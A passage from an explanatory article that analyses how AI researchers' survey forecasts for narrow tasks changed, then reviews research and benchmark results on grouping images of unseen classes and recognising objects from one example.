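| One picture | 1.20 | −2.25 to 4.65 |
| New viewpoint | 1.90 | 0.15 to 3.65 |
| Speech in noise | 2.74 | 1.06 to 4.41 |
| Random game | 2.40 | −1.49 to 6.30 |
| Atari in twenty minutes | 1.60 | −0.37 to 3.56 |
| Angry Birds | 0.22 | −0.64 to 1.08 |
| Long lists | 0.85 | −2.06 to 3.75 |
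| Subtitles | 2.70 | 0.77 to 4.63 |
| Unknown language | 2.52 | −0.66 to 5.70 |

If an interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no change. Of the four seeing and hearing tasks at the top of the table, only the new viewpoint and speech in noise have intervals entirely above zero. Among the other six tasks, only subtitles does. The estimate for unseen objects is close to zero, but its interval includes changes of about two years in either direction.

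Even the positive results are weaker than they look, because the test appears to compare waiting times rather than calendar dates. Grace and colleagues say they tested the "predicted time until a 50% chance" of HLMI, and answers to the task questions took the same form. The two rounds were about 14 months apart, so someone who expected AI to be able to do a task in 2030 both times would have given a wait about 1.2 years shorter in 2023 without changing their mind.

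The numbers of later and earlier dates fit this reading. Eleven tasks moved later in the aggregate forecasts, which use calendar years, but only five of the 32 have a longer wait in the tests. (The aggregate forecasts also include the fixed-years group, which may account for some of the difference.)

Subtracting 1.2 years from each figure gives a rough idea of how the calendar dates moved. The date for speech in noise moves about a year and a half earlier, with an interval that just includes zero. The new-viewpoint date moves about eight months earlier, but its adjusted interval runs from one year later to two and a half years earlier. The one-picture date hardly changes. The dates for grouping unseen objects and for Angry Birds both move about a year later. The margin of error is wide for unseen objects, while Angry Birds is the only one of the ten tasks whose adjusted interval excludes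 zero, and it does so narrowly. There is some evidence that researchers brought forward their dates for speech in noise, but none that they did so for grouping unseen objects.

The number of tests is another reason for caution. With 32 tasks and the usual 5% threshold, one or two would pass by luck on average even if nobody had changed their mind. Seven passed, so at least some of the waits probably did get shorter, but the test can't show which of the seven are luck. A strict correction for 32 tests would require a p-value (the probability of a gap at least this large if nothing had changed) below about 0.0016, and none of the tasks meets that standard. Speech in noise has a p-value of 0.012 and the new viewpoint has 0.037.

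The publication venues added in 2023 seem to have had little effect on the dates. For all ten tasks, respondents from the two original conferences and those who had published only at the new venues gave even-chance dates within about half a year of each other. The gaps were 0.14 years for unseen objects, 0.43 for one picture, 0.47 for the new viewpoint and 0.04 for speech in noise.

These gaps are too small to explain much. People from the original conferences made up 58% of the 2023 sample, so a gap of half a year between the groups would move the combined date by only about a fifth of a year. A few other tasks had larger gaps, including one of 4.5 years for beating professional testers at every Atari game.

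### How much do respondents disagree?

Individual forecasts vary far more than the averages for different conferences. Grace and colleagues note that respondents gave very different answers to many of the questions, which limits how many of those answers can be close to the truth.

The confidence intervals in the table above roughly show how much disagreement there was on each task. Each task drew a similar number of answers, so a wider interval mostly reflects a wider spread of opinion. The interval for one picture is about four times as wide as that for Angry Birds and 1.7 times as wide as that for unseen objects. The random game has the widest interval of the ten. This comparison understates the full range of views, because the trimmed mean leaves out the most extreme answers.

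The wording may explain some of the pattern. Angry Birds is a single game with a regular competition, so respondents had much the same test in mind. Recognising an object "to the extent that a typical human can" could mean many different tests, from identifying a platypus in clear photographs to identifying one from a glimpse in muddy water. A respondent who imagined the photographs could reasonably give a much earlier date than one who imagined the glimpse, even if they agreed about the technology.

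In 2016, people who had studied in Asia and people who had studied in North America gave very different dates for HLMI, but this gap did not extend to every forecast about particular jobs. For retail salespeople, the Asian group's date was 10 years away and the North American group's was 20. For lorry drivers, the dates were almost the same, at 10.2 and 10.6 years away.

Many respondents seem unaware of how much they disagree. In 2016, according to AI Impacts, more than half thought their views on the timing of HLMI differed "not much" from those of a typical AI researcher. In 2023 the figure was 44%, with another 46% choosing "a moderate amount" and 10% "a lot". The survey did not include this question for the narrow tasks. Researchers may know even less about their colleagues' views on those, since few people discuss when machines will be able to do them.

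## What does it take to group objects never seen before?

A machine meets this milestone if it can group pictures of unfamiliar things after training on other classes. The wording that Grace and colleagues print sets no pass mark. It also doesn't specify whether the machine is told the number of new classes or whether it may already have seen unlabelled pictures of them.

Computer vision researchers call this kind of problem category discovery. It involves sorting unlabelled images into classes that were absent from the labelled training data. Researchers have published results on versions close to the milestone since 2017, so we can say whether machines now meet it under each reading of its wording.

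### From embeddings to groups

Most systems look for clusters among the pictures' embeddings, and the simplest common method is k-means. The user chooses a number of groups, *k*, and the program places *k* centres among the embeddings. It assigns each picture to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its pictures, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

The result depends heavily on the embedding. If the program compares raw pixels instead, two photographs of the same platypus may be far apart because one has a darker background.

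### How researchers score a grouping

A clustering program produces numbered groups without names, so somebody has to decide which group stands for which class. The standard score, clustering accuracy, uses whichever pairing of groups and classes labels the most pictures correctly.

Suppose a program sorts 100 photographs into three groups:

| | Platypuses | Teapots | Lorries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 30 | 0 | 0 |
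| Group B | 10 | 25 | 5 |
| Group C | 0 | 5 | 25 |

There are six ways to pair three groups with three classes. Pairing A with platypuses, B with teapots and C with lorries makes 30 + 25 + 25 = 80 pictures correct, and the next best pairing makes only 40 correct. The accuracy is therefore 80%. In symbols,

accuracy = max over Π of (1/N) × (number of pictures for which ŷ = Π(y)),

where N is the number of pictures, y is a picture's true class, ŷ is its group, and Π is a one-to-one pairing of classes with groups. With 30 classes there are about 2.7 × 10³² pairings, but a procedure called the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without trying them all.

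Only one group can count for each class, so splitting a class lowers a program's score. If the program divides group A into 20 platypuses in water and 10 on land, both groups are still pure, but only the larger one can count as the platypus group, so the accuracy falls to 70%.

The score can also overstate the performance of a system that has to handle old and new classes together. In *No Representation Rules Them All in Category Discovery*, Vaze, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2023) found that a classifier without the usual safeguards assigned no pictures to new classes, yet its accuracy on those classes was above zero. If such a classifier puts 40 platypuses in with 30 cats, the best pairing may match the cat group to the platypus class, and the platypuses then count as correct. For this reason, they treat accuracy over all classes as the most important figure.

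### Learning whether two pictures belong together

Training on labelled pictures may also teach a network to judge whether two pictures show the same kind of thing, which is a more general skill than naming cats and lorries. Hsu, Lv and Kira (2017), in *Learning to cluster in order to transfer across domains and tasks*, built a system on this idea and tested it in almost exactly the conditions of the milestone. They trained it on 882 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, then drew 30 at random from the other 118 and had the system group about 39,000 pictures from them. They ran this test on three such random sets.

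The system has two networks. The first takes a pair of pictures and outputs "similar" or "dissimilar". It is trained on pairs from the labelled classes, where any two pictures with the same label count as similar. The second network gives each new picture a probability of belonging to each group, and it learns from the first network's outputs instead of labels.

If P and Q are the group probabilities for two pictures, the standard measure of how far Q departs from P is

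D(P, Q) = Σ p × log(p / q).

For a similar pair, the training loss is D(P, Q) + D(Q, P), which is lowest when the two pictures have the same probabilities. For a dissimilar pair, each term becomes 2 − D, or zero if D is above 2, so the loss is lowest when the probabilities are far apart. For example, with two groups, one picture might have probabilities of 90% and 10% and another 80% and 20%. The loss is about 0.08 if the first network classifies the pictures as similar and 3.9 if it classifies them as dissimilar. In the second case, training pushes the pictures towards different groups.

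On the new classes, the first network identified only 66% of the pairs that were similar, and 19% of the pairs it labelled similar were not. The final accuracy was still 73.8%. Hsu and colleagues suggest that the errors partly cancel out, because each picture belongs to many pairs and the correct judgements outweigh the wrong ones.

Most of that accuracy came from the embedding. Plain k-means scored 71.9% using the embedding from a network trained on the same 882 classes. *Learning to Discover Novel Visual Categories via Deep Transfer Clustering* (Han, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2019) shows this even more clearly on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. K-means scored 21.7% on raw images of characters from 20 of the alphabets, and 77.2% on embeddings of those images from a network trained on the other 30.

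Han and colleagues then improved the embedding and the groups together. Their method starts from k-means and calculates the probability p that each picture belongs to each group, based on its distance from the centres. It then makes a sharper target by squaring each probability and dividing by the size of the group:

q ∝ p² / (sum of p over all pictures in that group).

If a picture has probabilities of 80% and 20% for two groups of equal size, the targets are 94% and 6%. If the first group is twice as large as the second, the targets are 89% and 11%. This adjustment for size discourages one group from absorbing every picture. The network trains towards the targets, the program recalculates them, and the cycle repeats. This method reached 78.3% on the same ImageNet test. One weakness is that if a picture starts firmly in the wrong group, training tends to push it further into that group.

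### When the number of groups is unknown

These scores are for programs that were given the number of classes, 30. When the number was not given, Hsu and colleagues allowed 100 groups. Their own system's score then fell from 73.8% to 65.2%, and the score for k-means fell from 71.9% to 34.5%.

Much of the drop for k-means probably comes from splitting classes rather than mixing them up. With 100 groups and 30 classes, at least 70 groups can't be paired with a class, so every picture in them counts as an error. Normalised mutual information, another common measure, doesn't require this pairing. It measures how much information a picture's group gives about its class, and for k-means it fell only from 0.713 to 0.671. A person might find the groups sensible but too numerous.

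Labelled classes can help to estimate how many classes the unlabelled pictures contain. Han and colleagues set aside 82 labelled classes as probes, mixed their pictures with the unlabelled ones, and hid the labels of some of the probes. They ran k-means with different numbers of groups, then picked the number that best recovered the hidden probe classes and the number that gave the tightest, best separated groups. They averaged the two and then discarded any tiny groups. For the three ImageNet tests, each with 30 classes, the estimates were 34, 31 and 32. Accuracy with the estimated numbers was 77.6%, less than a percentage point below accuracy with the true number.

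Later methods estimate the number of groups at other stages of the process. *Learning Semi-supervised Gaussian Mixture Models for Generalized Category Discovery* (2023) describes a system that splits loose groups and merges overlapping ones during training, so the number changes as the embedding improves. Here too, not knowing the number can lower the score only slightly. A method called PIM scores 62.7% on photographs of 200 bird species when given the number, according to *SEAL* (2025), and 62.0% without it, according to *CoGe-GCD* (2026).

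### What self-supervised embeddings changed

In the work of 2017 and 2019, every unlabelled picture came from a new class. *Generalized Category Discovery* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2022) dropped this assumption because real collections usually contain both familiar and unfamiliar things. The system has labels for some pictures from some classes and must sort all the remaining pictures, including those from old classes. This is harder than the milestone in one respect, because the milestone's sorting stage involves only new classes.

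Earlier systems mostly learned the embedding from labels, which tends to make a network keep whatever separates the labelled classes and ignore the rest. If the labels cover only cats and lorries, the shape of a beak is of little use. Vaze, Han and colleagues instead started with an embedding from DINO, a network that Mathilde Caron and colleagues introduced in 2021 and trained on ImageNet photographs without their labels.

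DINO is self-supervised, meaning that its training signal comes from the images themselves. The program makes altered copies of a photograph, for example by cropping it or changing its colours. One network, the student, is trained to match the output that a second network, the teacher, gives for a different copy. The teacher is a slowly changing average of the student's earlier versions, which keeps its outputs fairly stable. Because the student has to produce similar embeddings for different views of the same object, it learns to rely on features that survive these alterations.

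Vaze, Han and colleagues then adjusted the embedding to the pictures at hand with a contrastive loss, which for each picture is

L = −log [ exp(z·z′/τ) / Σ exp(z·zₙ/τ) ].

Here z and z′ are the embeddings of two altered copies of the picture. The sum covers z′ and the other pictures in the batch, and τ controls how strongly the closest ones count. The loss is small when the two copies are close together and the other pictures are far away. A second term treats pictures with the same label as if they were copies of each other, so the labels influence the embedding without determining it.

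The final step is a version of k-means in which labelled pictures must stay in the group for their class, while unlabelled ones can join any group. Vaze, Han and colleagues estimated the number of groups by trying different values and keeping the one that gave the highest accuracy on the labelled pictures. Accuracy would fall with too few groups, because labelled classes would merge, or with too many, because they would split.

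Avoiding a conventional classifier made a large difference. A 2023 comparison by Vaze and colleagues includes RankStats+, an earlier method that trains a classifier on the old classes and was adapted to the mixed problem. On photographs of car models, it scored 61.8% on old classes and 12.1% on new ones. Plain k-means on the same DINO embedding, with no labels, scored 13.8% on the new classes, so learning to classify the old cars had, if anything, made the system worse at sorting the new ones. The 2022 method scored 29.9% on the new classes.

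A better embedding can matter more than a better method. DINOv2, a successor to DINO trained on 142 million images instead of ImageNet's roughly one million, raised the accuracy of plain k-means on birds from 34.3% to 67.6%, higher than any specialised method in the same comparison achieved with the original DINO. On aircraft, however, k-means improved only from 16.0% to 18.9%, while the 2022 method, which had some labels to learn from, scored 55.4% also using DINOv2.

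### The best recent results

The highest recent scores come from systems that also use language. *Multi-Modal Representation Learning via Semi-Supervised Rate Reduction for Generalized Category Discovery* (2026) presents SSR²-GCD, a system that starts from CLIP, a network trained on 400 million images paired with text. The table compares its accuracy on new classes with that of earlier methods. ImageNet-100 contains 100 ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-1k contains the full set of 1,000. In both, about half the classes are new.

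| Method | Starting network | ImageNet-100 | ImageNet-1k | Birds | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCD (the 2022 method) | DINO | 66.3% | 42.2% | 48.7% | 29.9% |
| SimGCD | DINO | 77.9% | 46.9% | 57.7% | 45.0% |
| Hyp-SelEx | DINO | 82.8% | – | 81.8% | 54.7% |
| GET | CLIP | 89.7% | 56.6% | 76.4% | 74.5% |
| SSR²-GCD | CLIP | 90.2% | 61.1% | 78.2% | 87.3% |

On ImageNet-100, the error rate on new classes has fallen from about one picture in three to one in ten. Progress on the full ImageNet has been slower, and the best system still puts nearly four in ten in the wrong group, partly because the full dataset has ten times as many classes and many more of them are similar enough to confuse.

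All the figures in the table assume that the number of classes is known. When the number is unknown, the best results on new classes in the *CoGe-GCD* comparison are 76.9% on ImageNet-100, 60.7% on birds and 40.6% on cars. Comparing these with the SSR²-GCD scores doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by not knowing the number, because the methods differ in other ways. Differences of three or four points between papers also mean little, since the 2022 method scores 77.9% over all ImageNet-100 classes without the number in one comparison and 74.1% with it in the other.

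Most of the leading system's ability comes from CLIP. With CLIP's networks left unchanged, the system scores 84.1% over all classes on CIFAR-100 (small pictures of 100 everyday things), 74.5% on birds and 86.0% on cars. Adjusting the networks raises these scores to 86.4%, 78.3% and 89.2%. The specialised methods still help. *When Recognition Meets Discovery* (2026), which uses the same standard collections and score, reports average gains from a new technique on every collection, even when the system starts from DINOv2.

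### Several correct ways to sort the same pictures

Some errors come from failing to see what is in a picture, and others from sorting by the wrong feature. In one test, Han and colleagues' system grouped some horses' heads with dogs because of their similar pose and colour. It also grouped some lorries with ships because the lorries stood beside the sea or were a similar colour to it, which would have been correct if the task were to sort by background.

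In 2023, Vaze and colleagues studied this problem by creating Clevr-4, a collection of computer-generated scenes that can be sorted by the objects' shape, texture, colour or number. Each property has ten classes, and knowing a scene's class for one property doesn't help predict its class for the others. When they ran k-means on DINOv2 embeddings, the groups matched the shapes with 98.1% accuracy. Accuracy was 11.6% for both texture and colour and 12.8% for number, close to the roughly 10% expected from chance.

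DINOv2 had found one of the four valid groupings almost perfectly, and no single grouping could match all four. Another network, MAE, learns by filling in hidden parts of images, and its embedding favoured colour instead, scoring 64.7% for colour and 13.5% for shape.

The labels have to show which grouping is wanted. If the labelled classes are "red" and "blue", the new ones should be colours too. Vaze and colleagues tested whether systems can pick this up when five of the ten classes have labels. Their own method did so only partly. Sorting by texture, it scored 99.0% on the old classes but 55.5% on the new ones, and sorting by number, it scored 96.6% and 65.2%. A network of the same kind with labels for every class averaged 99.0%, so it could tell the classes apart, and the difficulty lay in extending the rule to classes without labels.

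A strong embedding can even lower a method's score. SimGCD, one of the methods in the table above, scored 67.6% on number when it started with a small untrained network and 51.3% when it started with DINOv2. On texture, though, it scored higher with DINOv2 (76.5%) than with the untrained network (58.1%).

People who agree to sort by kind may still disagree about how finely to sort. In 2022, Vaze and colleagues pointed out that the photographs of cars could be labelled by manufacturer, model or exact variant, and argued that the labels, rather than anything in the images, define the right level of detail. *Learn to Categorize or Categorize to Learn?* (2023) goes further and notes that the field has never settled what a category is. Researchers can ignore this while the new classes are about as fine as the old ones, but it becomes crucial when they are finer or coarser.

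The survey's wording avoids the worst of this problem by requiring the labelled collection to be similar to the new one. ImageNet sorts pictures by the kind of object, and DINO and CLIP embeddings tend to group them the same way. It is less clear how fine the groups should be, because ImageNet has separate classes for many breeds of dog but only one for teapots. A system would lose marks for putting every terrier in one group, but also for separating china teapots from metal ones.

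### Were the new classes really unseen?

The ImageNet experiments of 2017 and 2019 fit the strictest sense of "previously unseen objects", because the networks were not exposed to the new classes before grouping them. The first network trained on 882 classes, and the new ones came from the other 118.

Starting from DINO weakens the claim that a system is grouping new classes, because DINO was trained on ImageNet. When a later system sorts supposedly new ImageNet classes, its starting network has usually already been trained on unlabelled photographs of them. Vaze, Han and colleagues chose a network trained without labels so that no extra labels would enter their experiment. They count a class as new if nobody has labelled it for the system, even if the system has been trained on many images of it.

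CLIP's training weakens it much further, because the pictures came with text. The 400 million images almost certainly include some platypuses, and some of those probably have the word "platypus" beside them. SSR²-GCD uses this knowledge directly. For each picture, it searches a list of tags and attributes for those that CLIP rates as most similar, and adds them to the information it uses for sorting. If the list includes the name of a supposedly new class, the system can come close to recognising and naming the object rather than discovering its class.

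It is hard to tell how much this earlier exposure raises the scores. Researchers have run SimGCD with both DINO and CLIP as starting points, which allows a rough comparison. On the new classes of the full ImageNet, whose pictures DINO had trained on, SimGCD scored 46.9% with DINO and 36.0% with CLIP. On new models of car, it scored 45.0% with DINO and 73.1% with CLIP. On ImageNet-100, it scored 77.9% with DINO and 81.9% with CLIP. The first two results fit the idea that systems do better with things they have seen before, but the third does not, and the two networks differ in much more than the pictures they trained on.

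Clevr-4 is evidence that these embeddings can help group unfamiliar pictures. Vaze and colleagues generated its scenes for a new dataset, so DINOv2 is unlikely to have been trained on them, yet k-means on DINOv2's embeddings separated ten shapes almost perfectly. However, cubes and rings are common objects, so this is a better test of grouping unfamiliar pictures than of grouping unfamiliar kinds of object.

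A cleaner test would remove the new classes before any training began. This is easy with ImageNet, where every picture has a label, but very difficult with hundreds of millions of pictures from the web, since somebody would have to find every picture of a platypus, for example. Researchers could instead photograph objects that did not exist when the training data were collected, such as newly designed products.

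### Which readings are met?

The milestone is met if "correctly" allows about one error in ten, the machine is given the number of classes, and it can be trained beforehand on unlabelled or captioned pictures. Under these conditions, SSR²-GCD groups pictures from about 50 new classes while also sorting pictures from about 50 old ones. If a useful but imperfect grouping is enough, Hsu and colleagues had met the milestone by 2017, with 74% accuracy compared with about 3% by chance.

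The case is weaker if the machine also has to work out the number of classes. The 76.9% accuracy on ImageNet-100 means almost a quarter of the pictures from new classes are in the wrong group. Some of those groups may still be sensible, because the score counts an unnecessary split as an error. If the new classes have to cover ImageNet's whole range, with hundreds at once, 61% accuracy is hard to call correct grouping.

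These results come from published research, but the survey is about what one of the best-resourced labs could build in under a year. Vaze and colleagues trained most of their 2023 models on a single graphics processor. A leading lab could use far more computing power and a larger network, so the published scores are best read as a minimum for what was feasible when they appeared.

The strict reading, in which the machine has never encountered the new objects in any form, is the hardest to judge. The 78% figure for 30 classes dates from 2019 and comes from ResNet-18, a small network by current standards. A much larger self-supervised network trained on ImageNet without the new classes would very probably do better, but how much better is uncertain. The 2023 verdict that this milestone had been met, which the section on accuracy examines, is therefore easier to defend under the looser readings.

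## What does it take to recognise an object after one picture?

To meet this milestone, a machine must recognise a new object in real scenes as well as a typical person can, after seeing one labelled image of it. The survey's example is recognising platypuses in nature photographs after seeing one picture of a platypus. In the question as Grace and colleagues print it, the machine may train beforehand on labelled images of other objects, and the scenes must cover a wide variety of settings.

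With only one picture of an object, a program has to estimate how far the class extends around a single embedding. It can't look for clusters, as it could when grouping many unfamiliar pictures.

The words "recognise" and "new" are both vague. "Recognise" could mean choosing the right name from a short list, or noticing a platypus in a photograph without being told to look for one. Finding an object that counts as "new" is as hard here as it was for grouping, at least with models trained on the web. The comparison with a typical human is clearer, but applying it requires testing people as well as machines.

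### What one picture leaves open

A photograph of a platypus in a stream is also a photograph of a brown animal, a mammal, something wet and one particular platypus. With only that photograph to go on, the label "platypus" could refer to any of these. Ten photographs of different platypuses, some of them on land, would rule out most of the alternatives.

Earlier experience has to supply what the picture leaves out. Someone who has seen many animals expects a name to apply to a species rather than to everything brown, and expects that species to appear away from water too. They also have a fair idea of what the far side of the animal looks like, although the picture doesn't show it. Even young children can learn a new visual category from a few examples, and sometimes from one, according to *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?*, a review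 of research on human and animal vision.

A machine needs some substitute for this experience. The main methods differ in where they get it.

### Comparing pictures

One approach is to train on pairs of pictures from familiar classes, as Hsu and colleagues did for grouping. *One-Shot Identification with Different Neural Network Approaches* (2026) describes a Siamese network as two identical networks that each take a different image. Training moves the two embeddings closer together if the labels match and further apart if they don't. To find platypuses, the program compares each new photograph with the one labelled picture. The network has no output for "platypus", so adding a class requires no further training.

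Matching networks (2016) and prototypical networks (2017) compare a new picture with examples of several classes at once. A prototypical network represents each class by the average embedding of its examples, called the prototype:

c = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_K) / K,

where z₁ to z_K are the embeddings of the K examples. If z is the embedding of the new picture and d is the squared distance between two points, the probability that the picture belongs to class i is

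P(i) = exp(−d(z, cᵢ)) / Σ exp(−d(z, cⱼ)),

with the sum running over all the candidate classes.

Suppose embeddings have only two dimensions, the platypus prototype is at (3, 1) and the otter prototype is at (1, 2). A new photograph has the embedding (2.5, 1.5). Its squared distance is 0.5 from the platypus prototype and 2.5 from the otter prototype, so the probability that it shows a platypus is 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or 88%.

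With one example per class, the prototype is that example, so an unusual picture can lead to a wrong classification. If the only platypus photograph shows the animal head-on and is embedded at (3, 4), the squared distance from the new photograph rises to 6.5 and the probability of a platypus falls to 2%. Two more photographs, at (3, 0) and (3, −1), would bring the average back to (3, 1). A system limited to one picture can't average out the unusual pose, so its embedding has to put a platypus at roughly the same point whichever way it faces.

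### Practice with single examples

A network that learns to name familiar classes gets no practice at learning from one example. Meta-learning, or "learning to learn", provides that practice. The training program picks some familiar classes at random, say 20, and gives the network one example of each. The network then classifies other pictures from those classes, and the program adjusts it to reduce its errors. Each round is called an episode, and the next one uses another set of classes. After thousands of episodes, researchers test the network on classes that appeared in none of them.

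Researchers usually train matching and prototypical networks this way. Another method, model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), uses episodes to find a good starting point for further training. If θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, a new task changes them by a small step:

θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ).

L is the error on the few labelled examples, ∇L gives the direction in which it rises fastest, and α sets the size of the step. MAML chooses θ so that the adjusted numbers, θ′, give a low error on other pictures from the same task. A network trained with MAML should need very few steps and examples to learn a new class, while an ordinary network might need hundreds of each.

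The newest approach skips this special practice. Researchers take a large network already trained on millions of images, such as CLIP or DINOv2, and leave it unchanged. They compute the embedding of the one labelled picture and give its label to new pictures with similar embeddings. The approach relies on the variety of images in the network's earlier training.

### Handwritten characters

The standard test format is "N-way, K-shot". The machine gets K labelled examples of each of N classes and has to assign a new picture to one of those classes. In a 5-way, 1-shot test it gets five labelled pictures, one per class, and guessing gives 20% accuracy.

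Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, provided an early comparison between people and machines. In the original test, the person or machine sees one image of a new character and must find the same character among 20 from the same alphabet. The table gives error rates from *The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019), which reviewed the first three years of results.

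| | Trained on 30 alphabets | Trained on 5 alphabets | 30 alphabets plus rotated characters | Easier test with mixed alphabets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.5% at most | – | – | – |
| Bayesian Program Learning | 3.3% | 4.0–4.3% | – | – |
| Simple neural network | 13.5% | 23.2% | – | – |
| Siamese network | – | – | 8.0% | – |
| Prototypical network | 13.7% | 29.3–30.8% | 6.0% | 4.0% |
| Matching network | – | – | – | 6.2% |
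| MAML | – | – | – | 4.2% |
| Attentive recurrent comparator | – | – | 1.5% | 2.5% |

The figure for people is an upper limit because they answered quickly and had no reward for accuracy. Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), which Lake and his co-authors developed themselves, represents each character as a small program for drawing it with a pen. It learns from recordings of people drawing other characters and reuses their strokes. Knowing these strokes is why it needs so few alphabets, but it helps little with photographs, which aren't made of pen strokes.

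Neural networks' scores improved greatly between 2015 and 2018, partly because researchers made the test easier. Many used a version that mixes characters from different alphabets, which are easier to tell apart. They also created extra training classes by rotating each character by 90, 180 and 270 degrees. When Lake and colleagues ran a prototypical network on the original test, its error rate was 13.7%, compared with 4.0% on the easier one. The attentive recurrent comparator, which alternates between two images several times, reached an error rate of 1.5% on characters from the same alphabet, but only after training on rotated and distorted copies.

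A machine had therefore matched people on Omniglot by 2015, the year before the first survey, and a neural network had done so by about 2017. But the network may have needed more experience than a person does. Most people have learnt one alphabet or a few, and when trained on five alphabets the prototypical network made about seven times as many errors as BPL. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) notes that BPL had kept the record on the 20-way test among systems trained without altered copies of the characters. This objection matters for theories of human learning but not for the forecast, because the milestone doesn't limit experience with other objects.

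### Why a short list makes the task easier

Omniglot characters are black drawings on a white background, always seen from the front. miniImageNet, another popular test, uses photographs, but a model typically has to choose among only five random classes, which may well include nothing easily confused with a platypus.

Accuracy depends heavily on the number of candidate classes. Suppose the right class beats any one rival 98% of the time, and the results against different rivals are independent. With five candidates, accuracy is 0.98⁴, or 92%. With 100 candidates, it is 0.98⁹⁹, or 14%. In practice accuracy falls less steeply, because the right class tends to beat all its rivals when the picture is clear and lose to several when it is poor. Even so, a high score on a five-way test is weak evidence of a high score on a hundred-way one.

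In these tests, one of the candidates is also always right, whereas someone looking for platypuses in nature photographs can't assume that any given photograph shows one. Suppose one photograph in 1,000 shows a platypus, and a system finds every platypus but also raises a false alarm on 1% of the other photographs. Among 100,000 photographs, it would find 100 platypuses and raise 999 false alarms. About ten in every eleven photographs it flagged would be false alarms, even though it classified 99% of all the photographs correctly.

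### Unfamiliar classes in 2026

Current vision-language models, which take images and text as input, have made miniImageNet almost useless as a test of learning from one picture. In *Decompose, Compare, and Decide*, Wang, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) tested three of these models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Given five class names and no example pictures, the models chose the right name with average accuracies of 91% to 95% on six standard image collections.

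Adding one labelled picture of each class made the results worse. InternVL3's average fell from 90.7% to 72.2%, and Qwen2.5-VL's fell from 92.2% to 76.0%. The models already associated the names with the right kinds of picture, so the examples added little and seem to have interfered. *Mimicking or Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes tasks that have a definite answer without any examples from tasks that make sense only with them, such as recognising objects with invented category names. The milestone is about the second kind of task, and a test with real platypuses no longer qualifies because models already know the name.

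Wang and colleagues therefore added six collections on which the models did poorly when given only the class names: Lego bricks, industrial parts, yoga poses, Egyptian hieroglyphs, flying insects and Arabic sign language. One example per class raised Qwen3-VL's average on these collections from 57.0% to 76.9%. They also tested every collection with the names replaced by labels like "Class 1" and "Class 2", so that the model had to rely on the pictures.

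| One example of each of five unnamed classes | Six standard collections | Six unfamiliar collections |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, nearest embedding | 73.6% | 56.1% |
| DINOv2, nearest embedding | 86.7% | 63.7% |
| SigLIP, nearest embedding | 85.1% | 72.6% |
| InternVL3, all pictures at once | 23.5% | 23.4% |
| InternVL3, pairs | 86.5% | 73.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, all pictures at once | 42.4% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, pairs | 92.8% | 74.0% |
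| Qwen3-VL, all pictures at once | 28.9% | 26.6% |
| Qwen3-VL, pairs | 88.9% | 68.9% |

InternVL3 and Qwen3-VL did little better than guessing when all the pictures were in a single prompt. The "pairs" rows show the same models tested on two pictures at a time. The program gives the model the new picture and one of the examples, and asks whether they belong to the same class. It records the score the model assigns to the word "Yes" before it answers, repeats this for the other four examples, and chooses the class with the highest score. This is essentially the Siamese approach with a much larger network.

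The recovery means that the models could already detect the relevant similarities but failed to keep track of several labelled pictures and apply them to a new one. *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?* (2026) found a similar weakness with much simpler material: coloured circles, triangles, squares and stars. Models learned less well from a few image examples than from a few text examples.

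Even with pairs, the best result on the unfamiliar collections is only slightly better than that of SigLIP, a network similar to CLIP that needs no conversation. About a quarter of the answers are wrong, with only five classes to choose from.

A hint about the kind of class improves the result. When Wang and colleagues restored the class names and replaced the general word "class" with "yoga pose", "insect species" or another suitable term, Qwen3-VL's average on the unfamiliar collections reached 85.2%, with scores ranging from 72.9% for Lego bricks to 97.4% for insects. The hint supplies some of the information that one picture lacks about which similarities matter. To recognise a yoga pose, for example, the model should ignore the person, the clothes and the room. The survey's question doesn't rule out such a hint, and a person shown a platypus would know without one that it was an animal.

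These figures come from small models that anyone can download, so a leading lab's best model may well do better.

### Newly made objects

One way to avoid familiar classes is to manufacture the objects. For *Classifying Novel 3D-Printed Objects without Retraining*, Mathioulakis, Radevski and colleagues (2026) printed 100 objects in white plastic and used smart glasses to take about ten photographs of each while someone turned it by hand. The photographs are new, but the designs come from a public collection, so the models' training data could have included pictures of some of them.

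They used the prototype method, with one change. Instead of the distance between embeddings, the program compares their directions:

similarity = (z · c) / (|z| × |c|),

which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It chooses the object with the highest similarity.

Guessing among 100 candidates would be right 1% of the time. CLIP scored 27.1% and DINOv2 scored 61.8%. The researchers then trained DINOv2 further on computer-generated images of 6,000 other objects, using a contrastive loss that paired views of one object from slightly different angles instead of altered copies of one picture. Accuracy rose to 76.5%, and the right object was among the top five candidates 94.0% of the time. Training on the same objects without the changes of angle raised accuracy to only 68.9%, so about half of the improvement came from learning how rotation changes an object's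 appearance.

A single picture can't supply this kind of knowledge, but the system had 24 computer-generated views from all around each object, which were averaged into a prototype. Accuracy rose with the number of views, then levelled off after about 16. A test with one photograph per object would be harder. Plain backgrounds also made the task easier, and the person taking the photograph held the object inside a frame, so the system didn't have to find it.

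However, the 100 objects were white and untextured, which may make them harder to tell apart than most things a person would want to recognise. The best system scored 63.4% on the 18 that closely resembled another object in the set, including some mirror images. Nobody tested people on these photographs, but people might struggle with the mirror images too.

### Finding the object in a scene

The platypus may fill only a small corner of a nature photograph. An embedding of the whole photograph then mostly describes the river and the trees, so comparing it with a close-up of a platypus may fail even if the network represents platypuses well. The system first has to find the animal, either by detection, which usually marks its location with a box, or by segmentation, which marks every pixel that belongs to it. The system can then compare the animal alone with the example.

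Standard detectors cover a fixed list of classes, so they need more training before they can find anything new. Robotics researchers have been working on faster methods because a robot may have to handle objects that nobody planned for. *Show, Don't Tell* (2026) presents a system that trains a detector on one video of a person handling the new objects. The detector then looks for them in other videos, including some from the hand camera of a four-legged robot.

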